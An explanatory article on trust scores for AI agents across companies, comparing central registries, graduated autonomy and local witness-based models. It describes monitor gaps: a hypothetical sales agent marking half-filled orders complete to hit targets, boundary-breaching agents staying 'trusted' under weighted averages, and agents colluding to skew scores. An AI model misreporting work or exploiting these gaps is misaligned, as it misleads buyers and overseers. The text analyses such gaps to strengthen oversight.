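# Central and local trust scoring in multi-agent systems, with escalation to humans

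## What trust scores are and who acts on them

A trust score is a number or grade that a system computes from records of past behaviour and uses to decide what a person or program may do. Online marketplaces have scored buyers and sellers this way since the 1990s. The same methods now apply to AI agents, which are programs, today usually built on a large language model, that plan and take actions towards a goal for a person or organisation. When agents from different companies deal with one another, somebody has to decide which to rely on and which to restrict or stop. One body can compute a central score for each agent that everyone uses, or each agent or company can compute its own local scores of the others, in which case the same agent may receive different scores. Under either arrangement, the system can escalate doubtful decisions, which means passing them to a person with authority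 to make them.

### A purchasing network

Suppose a hospital group buys gloves, dressings and cleaning supplies through an agent. The agent compares offers from several suppliers' sales agents, bargains over price and places orders. One of those sales agents works for a medical wholesaler and delegates deliveries to a haulier's booking agent. A chain of care homes buys from the same wholesaler. All four companies have signed the terms of a shared platform, whose operator keeps a register of the agents' identities and a log of their messages.

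For eight months the wholesaler's agent fills every order. Then it starts confirming large orders that the wholesaler cannot meet, shipping half the goods and marking the orders complete. Small orders still arrive in full. The hospital group buys in bulk, so it sees an agent going wrong. The care homes order a few boxes at a time and see a good supplier, while the haulier sees a customer that pays on time. The operator sees more disputes but cannot tell who is right. The cause might be a faulty stock feed, or the agent might have found a dishonest way to hit a sales target. Stopping the agent would protect the hospital group but could leave the care homes without gloves.

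Parts of such a network already exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf within set limits. People still negotiate for the suppliers. The companies the researchers consulted rarely connected agents to one another by design, so the full network would be a near-term extension of working systems.

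### Four jobs

The word "centralised" is ambiguous because it can apply to any of four jobs: observing the agent, combining the observations into a judgement, deciding what to do about it, and enforcing the decision. Earlier work separated some of these. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) distinguished the engine that calculates a rating from the mechanism that carries ratings to the people who need them, and noted that its engine could run in a central or a distributed setting. Ruohomaa and Kutvonen (2005) treated setting an initial level of trust, observing behaviour and updating the trust as separate tasks.

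Either the centre or the participants can do each of the four jobs, regardless of who does the others. In the purchasing network, the hospital group can count boxes on its own loading dock, or the operator can read the log. The operator can publish a score and leave every buyer free to ignore it, or publish no score and still be the only party able to cut an agent off. Real and proposed systems divide the jobs in several ways. The first two rows below follow the account of online reputation in Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007); the last two come from a worked example of price collusion in Reid and colleagues.

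| System | Observing | Combining | Deciding | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-site feedback | Each trader | The site | Each trader | Each trader, by declining to deal |
| Distributed file-sharing reputation | Each user | Each user | Each user | Each user |
| Duty to withdraw a colluding sales agent | Each seller, on its own agent | Each seller | The marketplace, by a rule fixed in advance | Each seller |
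| Automatic halt on matching price rises | The marketplace | The marketplace | The marketplace | The marketplace |

An auction site of this kind is central in one of the four columns. Its operator is the scorer, which computes the score, and each buyer is a relying party, who acts on it. A miscalculated score misleads buyers, but each of them can still overrule it using private knowledge. Buyers can't do this when a marketplace halts trading on its own.

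Whether a centre exists depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Inside one organisation, a single owner can do all four jobs. Where several organisations accept common rules, as in the purchasing network, each governs its own agents, and the common rules govern interactions between organisations. On the open internet, no one has the authority to impose a score or a shutdown on everyone, and common services exist only where volunteers build them.

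### What goes into a score

A trust signal is any recorded fact that helps predict how an agent will behave. The most direct kind is an outcome observed first-hand, such as the hospital group's own count of a delivery. Jøsang notes that people typically give personal experience more weight than second-hand reports, and rely on reports when they have no experience of their own. The care homes, for instance, could learn about the half-empty shipments only from the hospital group.

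Reports create two problems. First, a good supplier may be a poor judge of other suppliers, so trust in an agent's work should be recorded separately from trust in its recommendations. Second, if the haulier repeats what it heard from the hospital group, a scorer may count one complaint twice. This is why Jøsang wants referrals to be based only on first-hand experience.

A verified identity does little to show that the wholesaler's sales agent will deliver, but it ties the agent's record to the wholesaler. Reid and colleagues observe that without lasting identities, an agent can escape a bad record by coming back under a new name. Anomaly alerts come from watching many agents at once. The operator may be the only one who can see a jump in disputes across the platform, or several sellers raising prices in step. An alert justifies only a closer look, because an unusual pattern can have an innocent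 cause.

These signals bear on both whether the agent can do the job and whether it is trying to. For software, "trying" is shorthand for the goals the agent actually pursues and the party it serves. Outsiders can easily confuse a failure of ability with a failure to try. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then notices the mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A seller whose order is then cancelled might suspect bad faith, although the problem was that the agent didn't recheck its limit.

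Past outcomes are better evidence of ability than of intentions, because a dishonest party can behave well for as long as doing so benefits it. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty in an open environment as a possible adversary, however cooperative it has seemed. That advice applies less on a platform with contracts and known members, though the wholesaler's eight good months would look the same in either case.

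### The simplest score

Suppose an agent has produced *s* good outcomes and *f* bad ones. The obvious score is the fraction that went well, *s*/(*s* + *f*). It treats an agent with two successes in two orders as perfect, and ranks it above an agent with 90 successes in 100. The beta reputation system of Jøsang and Ismail corrects this. It starts from the assumption that, before any evidence, every reliability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates that assumption with each outcome. The expected reliability is then

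(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. An agent with no history scores 0.5. The paper's example of seven good outcomes and one bad gives 8/10, or 0.8. Two successes out of two give 3/4, or 0.75, while 90 out of 100 give 91/102, or about 0.89, so the longer record now ranks higher.

The single number still leaves out most of the difference between the two agents. Under the same assumptions, the chance that true reliability is below 0.8 is about 51% for the agent with two successes and about 0.5% for the agent with 90 out of 100. A relying party that sees only 0.75 and 0.89 would not guess that the first score rests on almost no evidence and the second on a lot, so a useful score includes the amount of evidence behind it.

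The starting assumption is also a policy choice. In Jøsang's more general version, the people who set up the system choose a base rate, which is the score of an agent nobody has yet rated. With a base rate of 0.9 and the same weight of two imaginary outcomes, the newcomer with two successes scores 0.95 and the agent with 90 out of 100 scores 0.90, so the ranking reverses again. A high base rate lets new companies into the market easily, but it also gives a high starting score to a bad agent that has just changed its name.

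A score based on a long history changes little after recent failures. If the wholesaler's agent fills 240 orders properly and then fails 10 of the next 20, its score over the whole history is 251/262, still about 0.96. Jøsang and Ismail therefore reduce the weight of old feedback by multiplying the accumulated totals by a factor below 1 whenever new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9 per order, the agent's score falls from about 0.92 to about 0.55 over those 20 orders. The drawback is that the total weight of evidence never exceeds ten orders' worth, so even a flawless agent can't score above 0.92.

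### Where to draw the line

A trust score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold for it, and any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. A false suspension blocks an agent that was behaving properly. Missed harm is the damage done by an agent that the system left running.

Suppose that sound agents handle 95% of orders properly and bad ones 70%. The operator scores each agent on its latest 20 orders with the formula above and suspends any that score below the threshold. The last two columns show the results for a network of 1,000 agents, ten of them bad.

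| Threshold | Sound agents suspended | Bad agents left running | Sound agents suspended, of 990 | Bad agents stopped, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 26.4% | 0.8% | 262 | 9.9 |
| 0.85 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 75 | 9.6 |
| 0.80 | 1.6% | 10.7% | 16 | 8.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 23.8% | 3 | 7.6 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 avoids suspending about 72 sound agents but leaves two more bad ones active. Because bad agents are rare in this network, a strict threshold that looks accurate in percentage terms suspends mostly sound ones. More evidence reduces both kinds of error. With 100 orders per agent and a threshold of 0.85, both error rates drop below one in a thousand, but by then a bad agent has mishandled about 30 orders.

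Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so a formula for the score can't determine it. Jøsang distinguishes reliability trust, the estimated chance that something will perform, from decision trust, the willingness to depend on it. His example is an old rope hanging from a third-floor window. A person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, although the rope is equally likely to snap in both cases.

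By the same reasoning, buyers need different thresholds for the same seller. If a good order saves the buyer an amount *g* and a failed one costs it *l*, relying on the seller pays on average when its reliability exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). For the care homes, a missed box of gloves might cost $300 against a usual saving of $100, so the threshold is 0.75. For a hospital theatre with the same saving that must cancel operations at a cost of $9,900, it is 0.99. A seller scoring 0.89 is therefore acceptable to the care homes but not to the hospital. Some losses are too large for a buyer to risk at any odds, even when relying on the seller would pay on average.

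### From rated sellers to rated agents

The idea that a program could compute trust took shape in the early 1990s, and Stephen Marsh formalised it in his 1994 doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling. Around the same time, the encryption program PGP let users decide for themselves whose digital keys to accept, using certificates that other users had signed. Soon after, *Kasbah*, by Chavez and Maes, described a marketplace at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) where people created software agents to buy and sell goods for them. About two hundred people tried a revised version in October 1996.

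Online auctions then brought reputation scores into everyday use. eBay calculated a user's score by subtracting the number of negative ratings from the number of positive ones. *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms* (Zacharia and Maes, 2000) describes two complementary mechanisms for electronic commerce, one based on collaborative ratings and the other on a personalised evaluation of those ratings. This was an early form of the split between central and local scores. Users of file-sharing networks such as Gnutella and KaZaA risked downloading viruses or mislabelled files from strangers' computers, and some of these networks had no central server to collect ratings. Researchers responded with distributed schemes such as EigenTrust, which combines users' ratings of one another across a whole network.

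These methods carry over to agents built on language models, but the conditions are different. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw can repeat across every copy of an agent, that agents' identities are short-lived, and that failures can spread faster than people can step in. The infrastructure is still new. In January 2026, Mastercard began letting some Australian cardholders authorise agents to make purchases, and the merchant and the banks could see that an agent was buying. Project NANDA at MIT is building a registry that attaches signals such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts to agents. Reid and colleagues warn that these signals come from agents' reports on one another, so the agents could collude to distort them.

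Four positions compete over who should do the judging:

- One body should compute a single score for each agent, because it can bring together evidence that no participant holds alone.
- Each agent or company should judge for itself, because it knows its own stakes and can weigh its own experience.
- Companies should decide locally, while a central body keeps a limited power to override them when an agent endangers others.
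- Networks should rely on permissions that cap what any agent can do, and on guarantees that back its promises, instead of on scores.

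## The case for one central score

People who favour a central score argue that it combines what separate buyers know. In the purchasing network, the hospital group knows that its large orders arrive half filled, and the care homes know that their small orders arrive complete, but neither sees the other's deliveries. If every buyer reports its deliveries to the platform operator, the operator can work out that the wholesaler's agent fails on bulk orders.

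Pooling also gathers evidence faster. In the earlier example, both kinds of error became rare once the scorer had 100 orders per seller instead of 20. Five buyers with 20 orders each from the same seller can reach 100 by pooling their reports. The gain is smaller if the seller treats some buyers differently from others, as the wholesaler's agent does.

A central score most helps a buyer that has never dealt with a seller, because it draws on everyone else's experience with that seller. It also helps new sellers, which can build one record across all their customers instead of starting from nothing with each. Supporters add that a single formula treats agents with the same record the same way. The agents' owners also know in advance what score their agents must stay above.

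Some problems don't show up in any one agent's record. Microsoft (2026) describes a customer-service workflow in which ten agents could each stay within budget but together cost more than the whole workflow should. A limit on the total works only if one system adds up what all ten spend.

A central body can also act quickly once it has decided. The operator can withdraw credentials from the wholesaler's agent without first persuading the hospital group, the care homes and the haulier. If the companies later dispute what happened, they can consult one log instead of four partial ones.

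### How Microsoft's toolkit computes a score

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling agents, on 2 April 2026. It works with existing frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI. Its trust component, AgentMesh, keeps a central registry of agents. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification, requires every agent to have a named human sponsor, because nobody can hold a program legally accountable.

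The toolkit scores each agent on five dimensions. The weights below come from Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* and match those in the specification.

| Dimension | Weight | Typical signal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | The agent follows or breaks a written rule |
| Security | 0.25 | The agent stays within its permitted boundary or crosses it |
| Output quality | 0.20 | The recipient accepts or rejects the work |
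| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | The agent keeps to its computing budget or exceeds it |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | An identity check with another agent succeeds or fails |

Each signal has a value from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), which the software converts to a scale of 0 to 100. A dimension's score is a moving average that gives the newest signal a weight of 0.1:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × signal.

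The total is the weighted sum of the five dimensions, multiplied by ten to give a number from 0 to 1,000. New agents start at 500. The specification defines five tiers: "verified partner" from 900, "trusted" from 700, "standard" from 500, "probationary" from 300, and "untrusted" below 300. If an agent's total drops below 300, the system automatically revokes its credentials.

A separate monitor looks for sudden trouble and, by default, quarantines an agent that makes more than 100 tool calls in a minute, fails 20 times in a row, or asks ten times for something it has no permission to use. The quarantine ends automatically after 15 minutes. Microsoft deliberately keeps the monitor and the score separate, so a quarantine lowers the score only if the developer connects the two.

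Agents can use the scores to decide whether to deal with each other. In Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), another draft specification, an agent looks up its counterpart's score in the registry and by default refuses to deal with it if the score is below 700. The agent ignores any score that the counterpart reports about itself. It can reuse a successful check for 15 minutes, so it may take that long to learn of a revocation unless it asks for a fresh check.

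An agent's bad events can also lower its trading partners' scores. At the default settings, the most serious kind of event takes 100 points from the offending agent and 15 from any agent that has dealt with it at least 100 times. The hospital group's purchasing agent could therefore lose points because a supplier cheated it. Good standing doesn't spread this way, because the specification forbids an agent to trust a stranger merely because a trusted partner does.

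Each entry in the audit trail includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. The fingerprints can't show that an order was really complete when the wholesaler's agent marked it complete.

### The wholesaler's agent under this formula

When a task succeeds, the toolkit records a good signal for both policy compliance and output quality. When a task fails, it records a bad signal only for output quality. Microsoft explains that an agent can fail at a task while following every rule.

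If the other three dimensions stay at their midpoint of 50, a new agent needs 21 successful tasks in a row to raise its score from 500 to 700. On a shared platform, it can complete these tasks for several buyers, which is the advantage supporters claim for newcomers. But until then, it must find buyers willing to accept a score below the default of 700.

After eight months of filling every order, the wholesaler's agent would score about 725. Once half its orders fail, its output quality score falls towards 50, while its successful orders keep its policy compliance score near 100, so its total settles at about 625. Buyers that use the default threshold would rightly stop dealing with it. The system itself would never revoke it, because the total would only approach 525 even if every order failed from then on. The monitor wouldn't quarantine it either, because each small order that arrives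 in full resets the count of consecutive failures.

The default threshold is also hard on good suppliers. A sound agent that fills 95% of its orders averages 715 under the same assumptions, and one failure at that score lowers it to 696. The operator could choose a better threshold, but it would need data on how agents with different scores perform.

Equal treatment also depends on everyone using the same rules, and Microsoft's documents give several versions. In the tutorial, the "standard" tier starts at 400, so an agent at 450 is standard there but probationary under the specification. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* has a different formula, which combines compliance (0.35), task success (0.25), absence of unusual behaviour (0.25) and identity (0.15). It starts a registered agent at 600 if its sponsor is verified and at 450 if it has no sponsor. An unregistered agent found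 already running gets 200.

The documents also differ on what happens when an agent is idle. At the specification's default rate of two points an hour, an idle agent falls from 500 to the revocation threshold in 100 hours, or just over four days. Under the guide, an idle agent loses nothing for a week and then two points a day. The guide also requires a person to reinstate an agent after quarantine, whereas the tutorial's monitor releases it automatically. An operator would have to resolve these differences before it could promise consistent treatment.

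### Why an average needs hard rules beside it

Suppose an agent's security score falls to zero because it keeps trying to send data outside its permitted boundary, while its other four dimensions sit at the midpoint. The published weights give

10 × (0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 50) = 375.

The agent is on probation, but it is still 75 points above the revocation line. Its security score never reaches zero, because each breach removes only a tenth of what is left. After 20 breaches in a row, the total is about 390. If the agent is perfect in every other respect, the total can't fall below 750, so the agent stays in the "trusted" tier and passes other agents' default check.

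Microsoft's published Rust code, *agentmesh 3.7.0*, doesn't apply the weights. It takes a plain average of the dimensions that have received at least one signal, and it revokes an agent that scores below 200 instead of 300. The table compares the two versions, assuming all five dimensions have received signals.

| State of the agent | Published weights (revokes below 300) | Rust code (revokes below 200) |
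|---|---|---|
| All five dimensions at 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Security at 0, the rest at 50 | 375 | 400 |
| Security at 0, the rest at 100 | 750 | 800 |
| Security and policy compliance at 0, the rest at 50 | 250 | 300 |

Only the last agent under the published weights loses its credentials. In the Rust version, nine breaches in a row are enough to revoke an agent that has received only security signals. One successful policy check beforehand prevents this, because the average of the two dimensions then can't fall below 275, no matter how many breaches follow.

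An average lets good performance in one dimension make up for bad performance in another. This is reasonable for speed and quality, since a buyer may accept excellent work from a slow agent. It makes much less sense when an agent steals patient records, because efficiency can't offset the theft.

Heavier weights don't solve the problem. Security would need a weight above 0.7 for a security score of zero to push an otherwise perfect agent below 300, and the total would then be little more than a security score. The moving average also adds delay. At the default settings, one complete breach lowers a perfect agent's score from 1,000 to 975, whereas a fixed rule can block the agent at the first breach.

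The toolkit does include such rules. Developers can write policies that deny particular actions, and the monitor counts refused requests regardless of the total. But a rule against serious breaches has to come before any rule that depends on the score. The tutorial's sample policy allows everything a "verified partner" does before it considers other rules. An agent that breached its boundary in four of every ten security events, but was otherwise perfect, would average 900 and qualify as a verified partner about half the time.

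### Scores that unlock autonomy

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its latest 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%). An agent that scored zero on safety could still reach 80, so the design also sets a minimum safety score that strong results elsewhere can't offset.

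The total determines how much an agent may do without a person's involvement.

| Level | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list information |
| T2 | 41–70 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4 | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in testing. To move up, it must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of the new level for the whole window of 50 actions. An agent needs 76 to enter T3, for example, but stays there until it drops below 71. The gap stops agents near a boundary from switching back and forth. If safety falls below its minimum, or the system detects an attempt to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, the agent moves down at once.

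This treats newcomers more cautiously than Microsoft's default starting score of 500. An unknown agent can do some useful work at T1 and produce evidence while it can do little damage. This suits a hospital group introducing its own purchasing agent better than it suits a new supplier, because a sales agent that can only read and list can't complete a sale.

A gateway outside the agent's own program checks every tool call against the current rules and refuses any call that no rule permits. When one agent delegates a task to another, the lowest trust level in the chain applies, so an agent can't gain permissions by passing work to a more trusted one. Operators' decisions also affect the score. If they reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70. In an emergency, a single rule that denies everything stops all tool calls, typically within seconds.

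The design handles the averaging problem better than a total score alone does. But AWS offers its weights and boundaries as a starting template, and doesn't report how often they stop bad agents or hold back good ones.

### Blocking agents that may be compromised

Microsoft Entra, a service that controls who can sign in to an organisation's systems, takes a narrower approach. It looks for signs that an attacker has taken over an agent and does not assess how well the agent does its job. According to Microsoft's documentation, the ID Protection feature establishes a baseline of each agent's normal activity and flags departures from it.

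Four of its six detections concern the agent's sign-ins and access. They flag an agent that uses resources it doesn't usually touch, signs in far more often than usual, tries to reach resources it isn't authorised to use, or acts for a user whom the system already rates as risky. The other two are a match with known attack patterns and an administrator's finding that the agent is compromised. As of May 2026, all six worked only after the event, so they could limit an attack but not stop its first step.

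The detections feed into a risk level for each agent, and administrators can set a policy that blocks agents at a chosen level. Microsoft's template for such a policy, which was still a preview feature, covers every agent and resource and blocks agents at high risk. It starts in report-only mode, which shows administrators which agents it would have blocked. Microsoft warns elsewhere that without any such policy, Entra allows every agent's access request by default.

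Administrators can also correct the system. If they confirm that an agent is compromised, its risk becomes high and the blocking policy takes effect. If they mark the agent as safe, its risk returns to none and the system avoids flagging similar activity. They can also disable an agent, which stops all its sign-ins across Entra and connected applications.

Entra is the most convincing example of central scoring, because the organisation that runs the sign-in system sees every attempt and can refuse the next one. But Entra would probably not flag the wholesaler's agent, because the agent signs in at its usual rate, uses its usual resources and has permission to confirm orders, and only the buyers know that half the goods are missing.

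### Competing scorers, modelled on credit bureaus

The AWS design and Entra work inside one organisation, and Microsoft's toolkit needs all participants to use the same registry. The purchasing network involves four companies that may not agree on a registry. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), known as AGTP-TRUST, proposes a common format for scores that could be passed between companies. It is an internet draft, a working paper that Chris Hood of the company Nomotic submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The latest version dates from 30 October 2026, and the Task Force has not adopted it.

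Hood models AGTP-TRUST on credit bureaus. Lenders report payment histories to bureaus such as Experian and Equifax, each bureau turns them into a score, and a lender chooses which bureau to rely on. AGTP-TRUST would standardise the agents' identifiers, the records of what they did and the format of the scores. Each provider would choose its own scoring formula, and providers would compete on these formulas. Hood invites the existing credit bureaus to enter the market because they already have the means to collect data and handle disputes.

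A score under the draft is a number from 0 to 1, with the time the provider computed it. The provider digitally signs both, so an attacker can't put a new date on an old score. Before relying on a score, a buyer checks the signature, the score's range and age, and whether it recognises the provider. New agents should receive a score between 0.40 and 0.60. The draft records the strength of an agent's identity check separately.

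The acceptable age of a score depends on what is at stake. Hood recommends a maximum age of 24 hours for reading information, five minutes for changing outside systems and 30 seconds for a purchase. He also says providers should refresh the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. These recommendations conflict, because a score refreshed exactly every five minutes would be recent enough for a purchase only a tenth of the time.

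Hood warns providers against simple averages, for the reason shown by the 375-point example, and recommends letting a low score on certain dimensions dominate the total. He also advises against relying mainly on compliance with the provider's own policies, because such a score measures the provider's approval of the agent rather than how well the agent behaves. Compliance makes up a quarter of Microsoft's total. That is reasonable for a company that wants its own agents to follow its rules, but it makes the score less informative to an outside buyer.

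Scores are hard to compare because the draft leaves the formula open and defines only 0, 0.5 and 1. The care homes' threshold of 0.75 works only if a score of 0.75 means that about three orders in four succeed. But one provider's 0.75 might correspond to a success rate of 95% and another's to 60%. Providers could solve this by publishing how often agents at each score fail. The draft calls for public descriptions of their methods but not for these results.

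Competition between providers also loses some of the benefits of a single scorer. Hood accepts that two providers may legitimately score the same agent differently, and that an attacker who takes over a provider can issue any score for the agents under that provider's authority. He suggests, among other remedies, that buyers consult several independent providers. That limits the damage from one bad scorer, but buyers must then decide how much weight to give each provider. The hospital group might rely on one and the care homes on another, so the wholesaler's agent would again have two different scores.

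## The case for each agent judging for itself

People who favour local scores accept that the hospital group and the care homes score the wholesaler's agent differently. The agent fills small orders and fails on large ones, so each buyer's score is accurate for that buyer's orders. The buyers also need different thresholds because they have different amounts at stake, and each knows its own losses better than a platform operator does.

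Pooling works only under conditions that often fail. According to *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), adding up other buyers' outcomes is as good as observing them yourself if the seller behaves the same way towards every buyer, every buyer reports truthfully, and buyers agree on what counts as a success. The wholesaler's agent breaks the first condition because it treats buyers differently. The third can also fail, since a clinic with plenty of stock might call a half-filled order a success when a clinic running short would not.

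First-hand evidence is also the hardest to fake. A seller can easily invent a satisfied customer, but it has to deliver full boxes to improve the hospital group's own count. Like any record of the past, though, that count gives no protection against a seller that later starts to cheat.

An attacker who takes over a central scorer can change every buyer's view of every seller at once. With local scores, the attacker has to mislead the buyers one by one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, tested a similar weakness in a system where one agent directed the others. When they gave that agent hostile instructions, the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 84.3% to 13.7%. That agent assigned work rather than computing scores, but a captured scorer would have a similar reach.

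A local mistake also does less damage. If the hospital group wrongly drops a good supplier, the supplier loses one customer but can keep selling to the rest. The damage stays limited only if the agents make different mistakes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, every agent's checker ran on the same language model, so a blind spot in that model could have distorted all the local scores at once. Companies that buy their purchasing agents from the same vendor would face this problem too.

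### Adding other buyers' reports

A buyer that relies only on its own orders learns slowly, so most local methods let it ask others. Suppose it has seen *g* good outcomes and *b* bad ones from a seller. Each other buyer it asks, called a witness, reports its own counts, *gₖ* and *bₖ*. The buyer multiplies these by a discount *dₖ* between 0 and 1 and adds them to its own:

score = (1 + *g* + Σ *dₖgₖ*) / (2 + *g* + *b* + Σ *dₖ*(*gₖ* + *bₖ*)).

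When there are no witnesses, this reduces to the beta formula from earlier. At a discount of 0.2, five reported orders count as much as one of the buyer's own.

Li and colleagues use a version of this rule in RAPS, a system in which language-model agents pass work to one another without a central controller. Each agent keeps three ratings of every peer it deals with: one from its own experience, one for the peer's reliability as a witness, and an overall rating that combines the evidence. A rating consists of a good count and a bad count, which both start at 1. The paper treats high ratings as bad, so the version here reverses them to match the other scores. After each outcome, the agent updates the counts as follows, with *s* = 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one:

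good count = 0.9 × old good count + *s*

bad count = 0.9 × old bad count + (1 − *s*).

The rating is the good count divided by the sum of the good and bad counts. A newcomer starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.32 after one bad outcome and 0.23 after two. RAPS passes work only to peers rated above 0.30, so on direct experience alone, two failures exclude a newcomer. A peer with a long perfect record would have to fail 12 times in a row to be excluded. One that failed half the time would average 0.5 and usually stay in use. Li and colleagues chose the 0.30 threshold for teams of agents answering test questions, and a hospital buying gloves would need a much higher one.

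In RAPS, an agent that consults witnesses compares each report with its own overall rating and divides the difference by their combined uncertainty. If the result reaches a set tolerance, the agent records a bad outcome against the witness. It then adds the reports that passed the test and those from witnesses it already trusts, discounting them all equally. It leaves out the rest instead of discounting them further.

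The test gives the least protection to buyers with little or no experience of their own, which need reports most. Suppose the tolerance is 2 and a witness claims 500 good orders and no bad ones. A buyer that has seen six good orders and four bad would reject the claim, because the gap is about 3.0 times the combined uncertainty. A buyer with no experience would accept it, because the gap is only about 1.7 times the combined uncertainty. That buyer's own estimate is so uncertain that almost any claim is compatible with it.

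Honest reports can also outweigh a buyer's own evidence. Because of the 0.9 factor, a witness with long experience holds counts that add up to about ten. At a discount of 0.1, its report weighs as much as one order the buyer saw for itself. But the rule adds the witness's whole record again each time the buyer asks, so a buyer that consults five such witnesses after every order gives their reports five times the weight of its own experience. Li and colleagues want reports to adjust first-hand evidence without overwhelming it. Whether the reports do so depends on the number of witnesses and on the discount, for which the paper gives no value.

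### Discounting a witness by its record

TRAVOS, the model that Teacy and colleagues published twenty years earlier, deals with both problems more carefully. A buyer first calculates the probability that its estimate of the seller's reliability is close to the true value. It asks witnesses only if that probability is too low, so an experienced buyer doesn't risk bad reports for little gain.

The buyer then checks what happened after similar reports from the same witness. Teacy and colleagues illustrate this with five equal bands of reliability from 0 to 1. If the witness now rates a seller in the top band, the buyer looks back at every seller the witness placed in that band and counts the successes and failures among its own later orders from them. The witness's accuracy is the probability, given those orders, that the true success rate was in the top band. With no such orders, each band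 is equally likely and the accuracy is 0.2.

A witness can gain influence by claiming a huge number of orders. In Teacy and colleagues' example, a score of 0.66 based on roughly 800 outcomes falls to 0.61 when the buyer adds a report of about 400 outcomes, half of them bad. If the report claims about 10,000 outcomes, also half of them bad, the score falls to 0.51. TRAVOS therefore moves the average and spread of each report towards the values they would have with no information, by an amount that depends on the witness's accuracy. This shrinks large claims much more than small ones. At an accuracy of 0.5, a report of ten orders keeps about a quarter of its weight, while a report of 500 good orders keeps about 1%.

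The table applies the TRAVOS equations to the buyer with six good orders and four bad, which on their own give a score of 0.58. The witness claims 500 good orders and no bad ones. If the buyer took that claim at face value, the score would rise to 0.99.

| Buyer's orders after the witness's earlier praise | Witness's accuracy | What the claim counts as | Buyer's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.1 good orders, 0.4 bad | 0.60 |
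| Ten, all good | 0.91 | 56 good orders, 1.7 bad | 0.90 |
| Ten, five of them good | 0.01 | Almost nothing | 0.58 |

The buyer counts a stranger's 500 reported orders as about one until it has tested the stranger's advice. The drawback is that this also discounts an honest stranger whose 500 orders are real. A witness can also lose influence without lying. If the wholesaler's agent keeps serving the care homes well, the care homes' truthful praise will look inaccurate to the hospital group, which is right to give it less weight for its own purposes.

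### Separate scores for separate kinds of work

A buyer that places both small and large orders needs two scores for the wholesaler's agent. Suppose all 200 of its small orders arrived in full, but only 10 of its 20 large ones did. The combined record is 210 out of 220, or 95%, which would mislead anyone about to place a large order.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that manages a memory shared by several agents. When two agents write contradictory facts, the software weighs how recent each claim is, how good its evidence is and how much to trust the agent that wrote it. It keeps a separate trust score for each agent in each domain. One shared program keeps these scores, but a local judge could compute its own in the same way.

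For high-stakes decisions, Jlassi and colleagues replace the plain success rate with a cautious estimate called the Wilson lower bound. It is the bottom of a 95% confidence interval, roughly the lowest reliability that fits the record. With *n* outcomes, a success rate of *p* and *z* = 1.96, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Record | Success rate | Lower bound |
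|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 10 of 20 (the large orders) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 200 of 200 (the small orders) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

An agent with 18 successes in 20 scores 0.70 under the lower bound, instead of its raw success rate of 0.90, and it can close most of the gap only by doing more work. Because the score reflects the amount of evidence, a buyer that sees only one number is less likely to overrate a short record. New agents need careful handling, however. Jlassi and colleagues start an unknown agent at a neutral 0.5, but the lower bound for a perfect record doesn't pass 0.5 until the fourth success. If a system switched from the neutral score to the lower bound after the first outcome, the agent's score would fall even if that outcome was a success.

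Scores also drift back towards 0.5, halving their distance from it every 30 days. An idle agent's score falls from 0.90 to 0.70 after one month and 0.60 after two. This makes sense for software, because the owner may have changed the model or its instructions. The same rule raises a bad agent's score from 0.10 to 0.30 in a month, so its owner can recover much of the lost score by waiting.

Trust scores don't carry over between domains. An agent with an excellent record in coding starts at 0.5 the first time it does medical work. This stops an agent from building up trust on easy work and then relying on it where mistakes are dangerous. It also discards some useful evidence, since an agent that ignores instructions when writing code may well ignore them when doing medical work.

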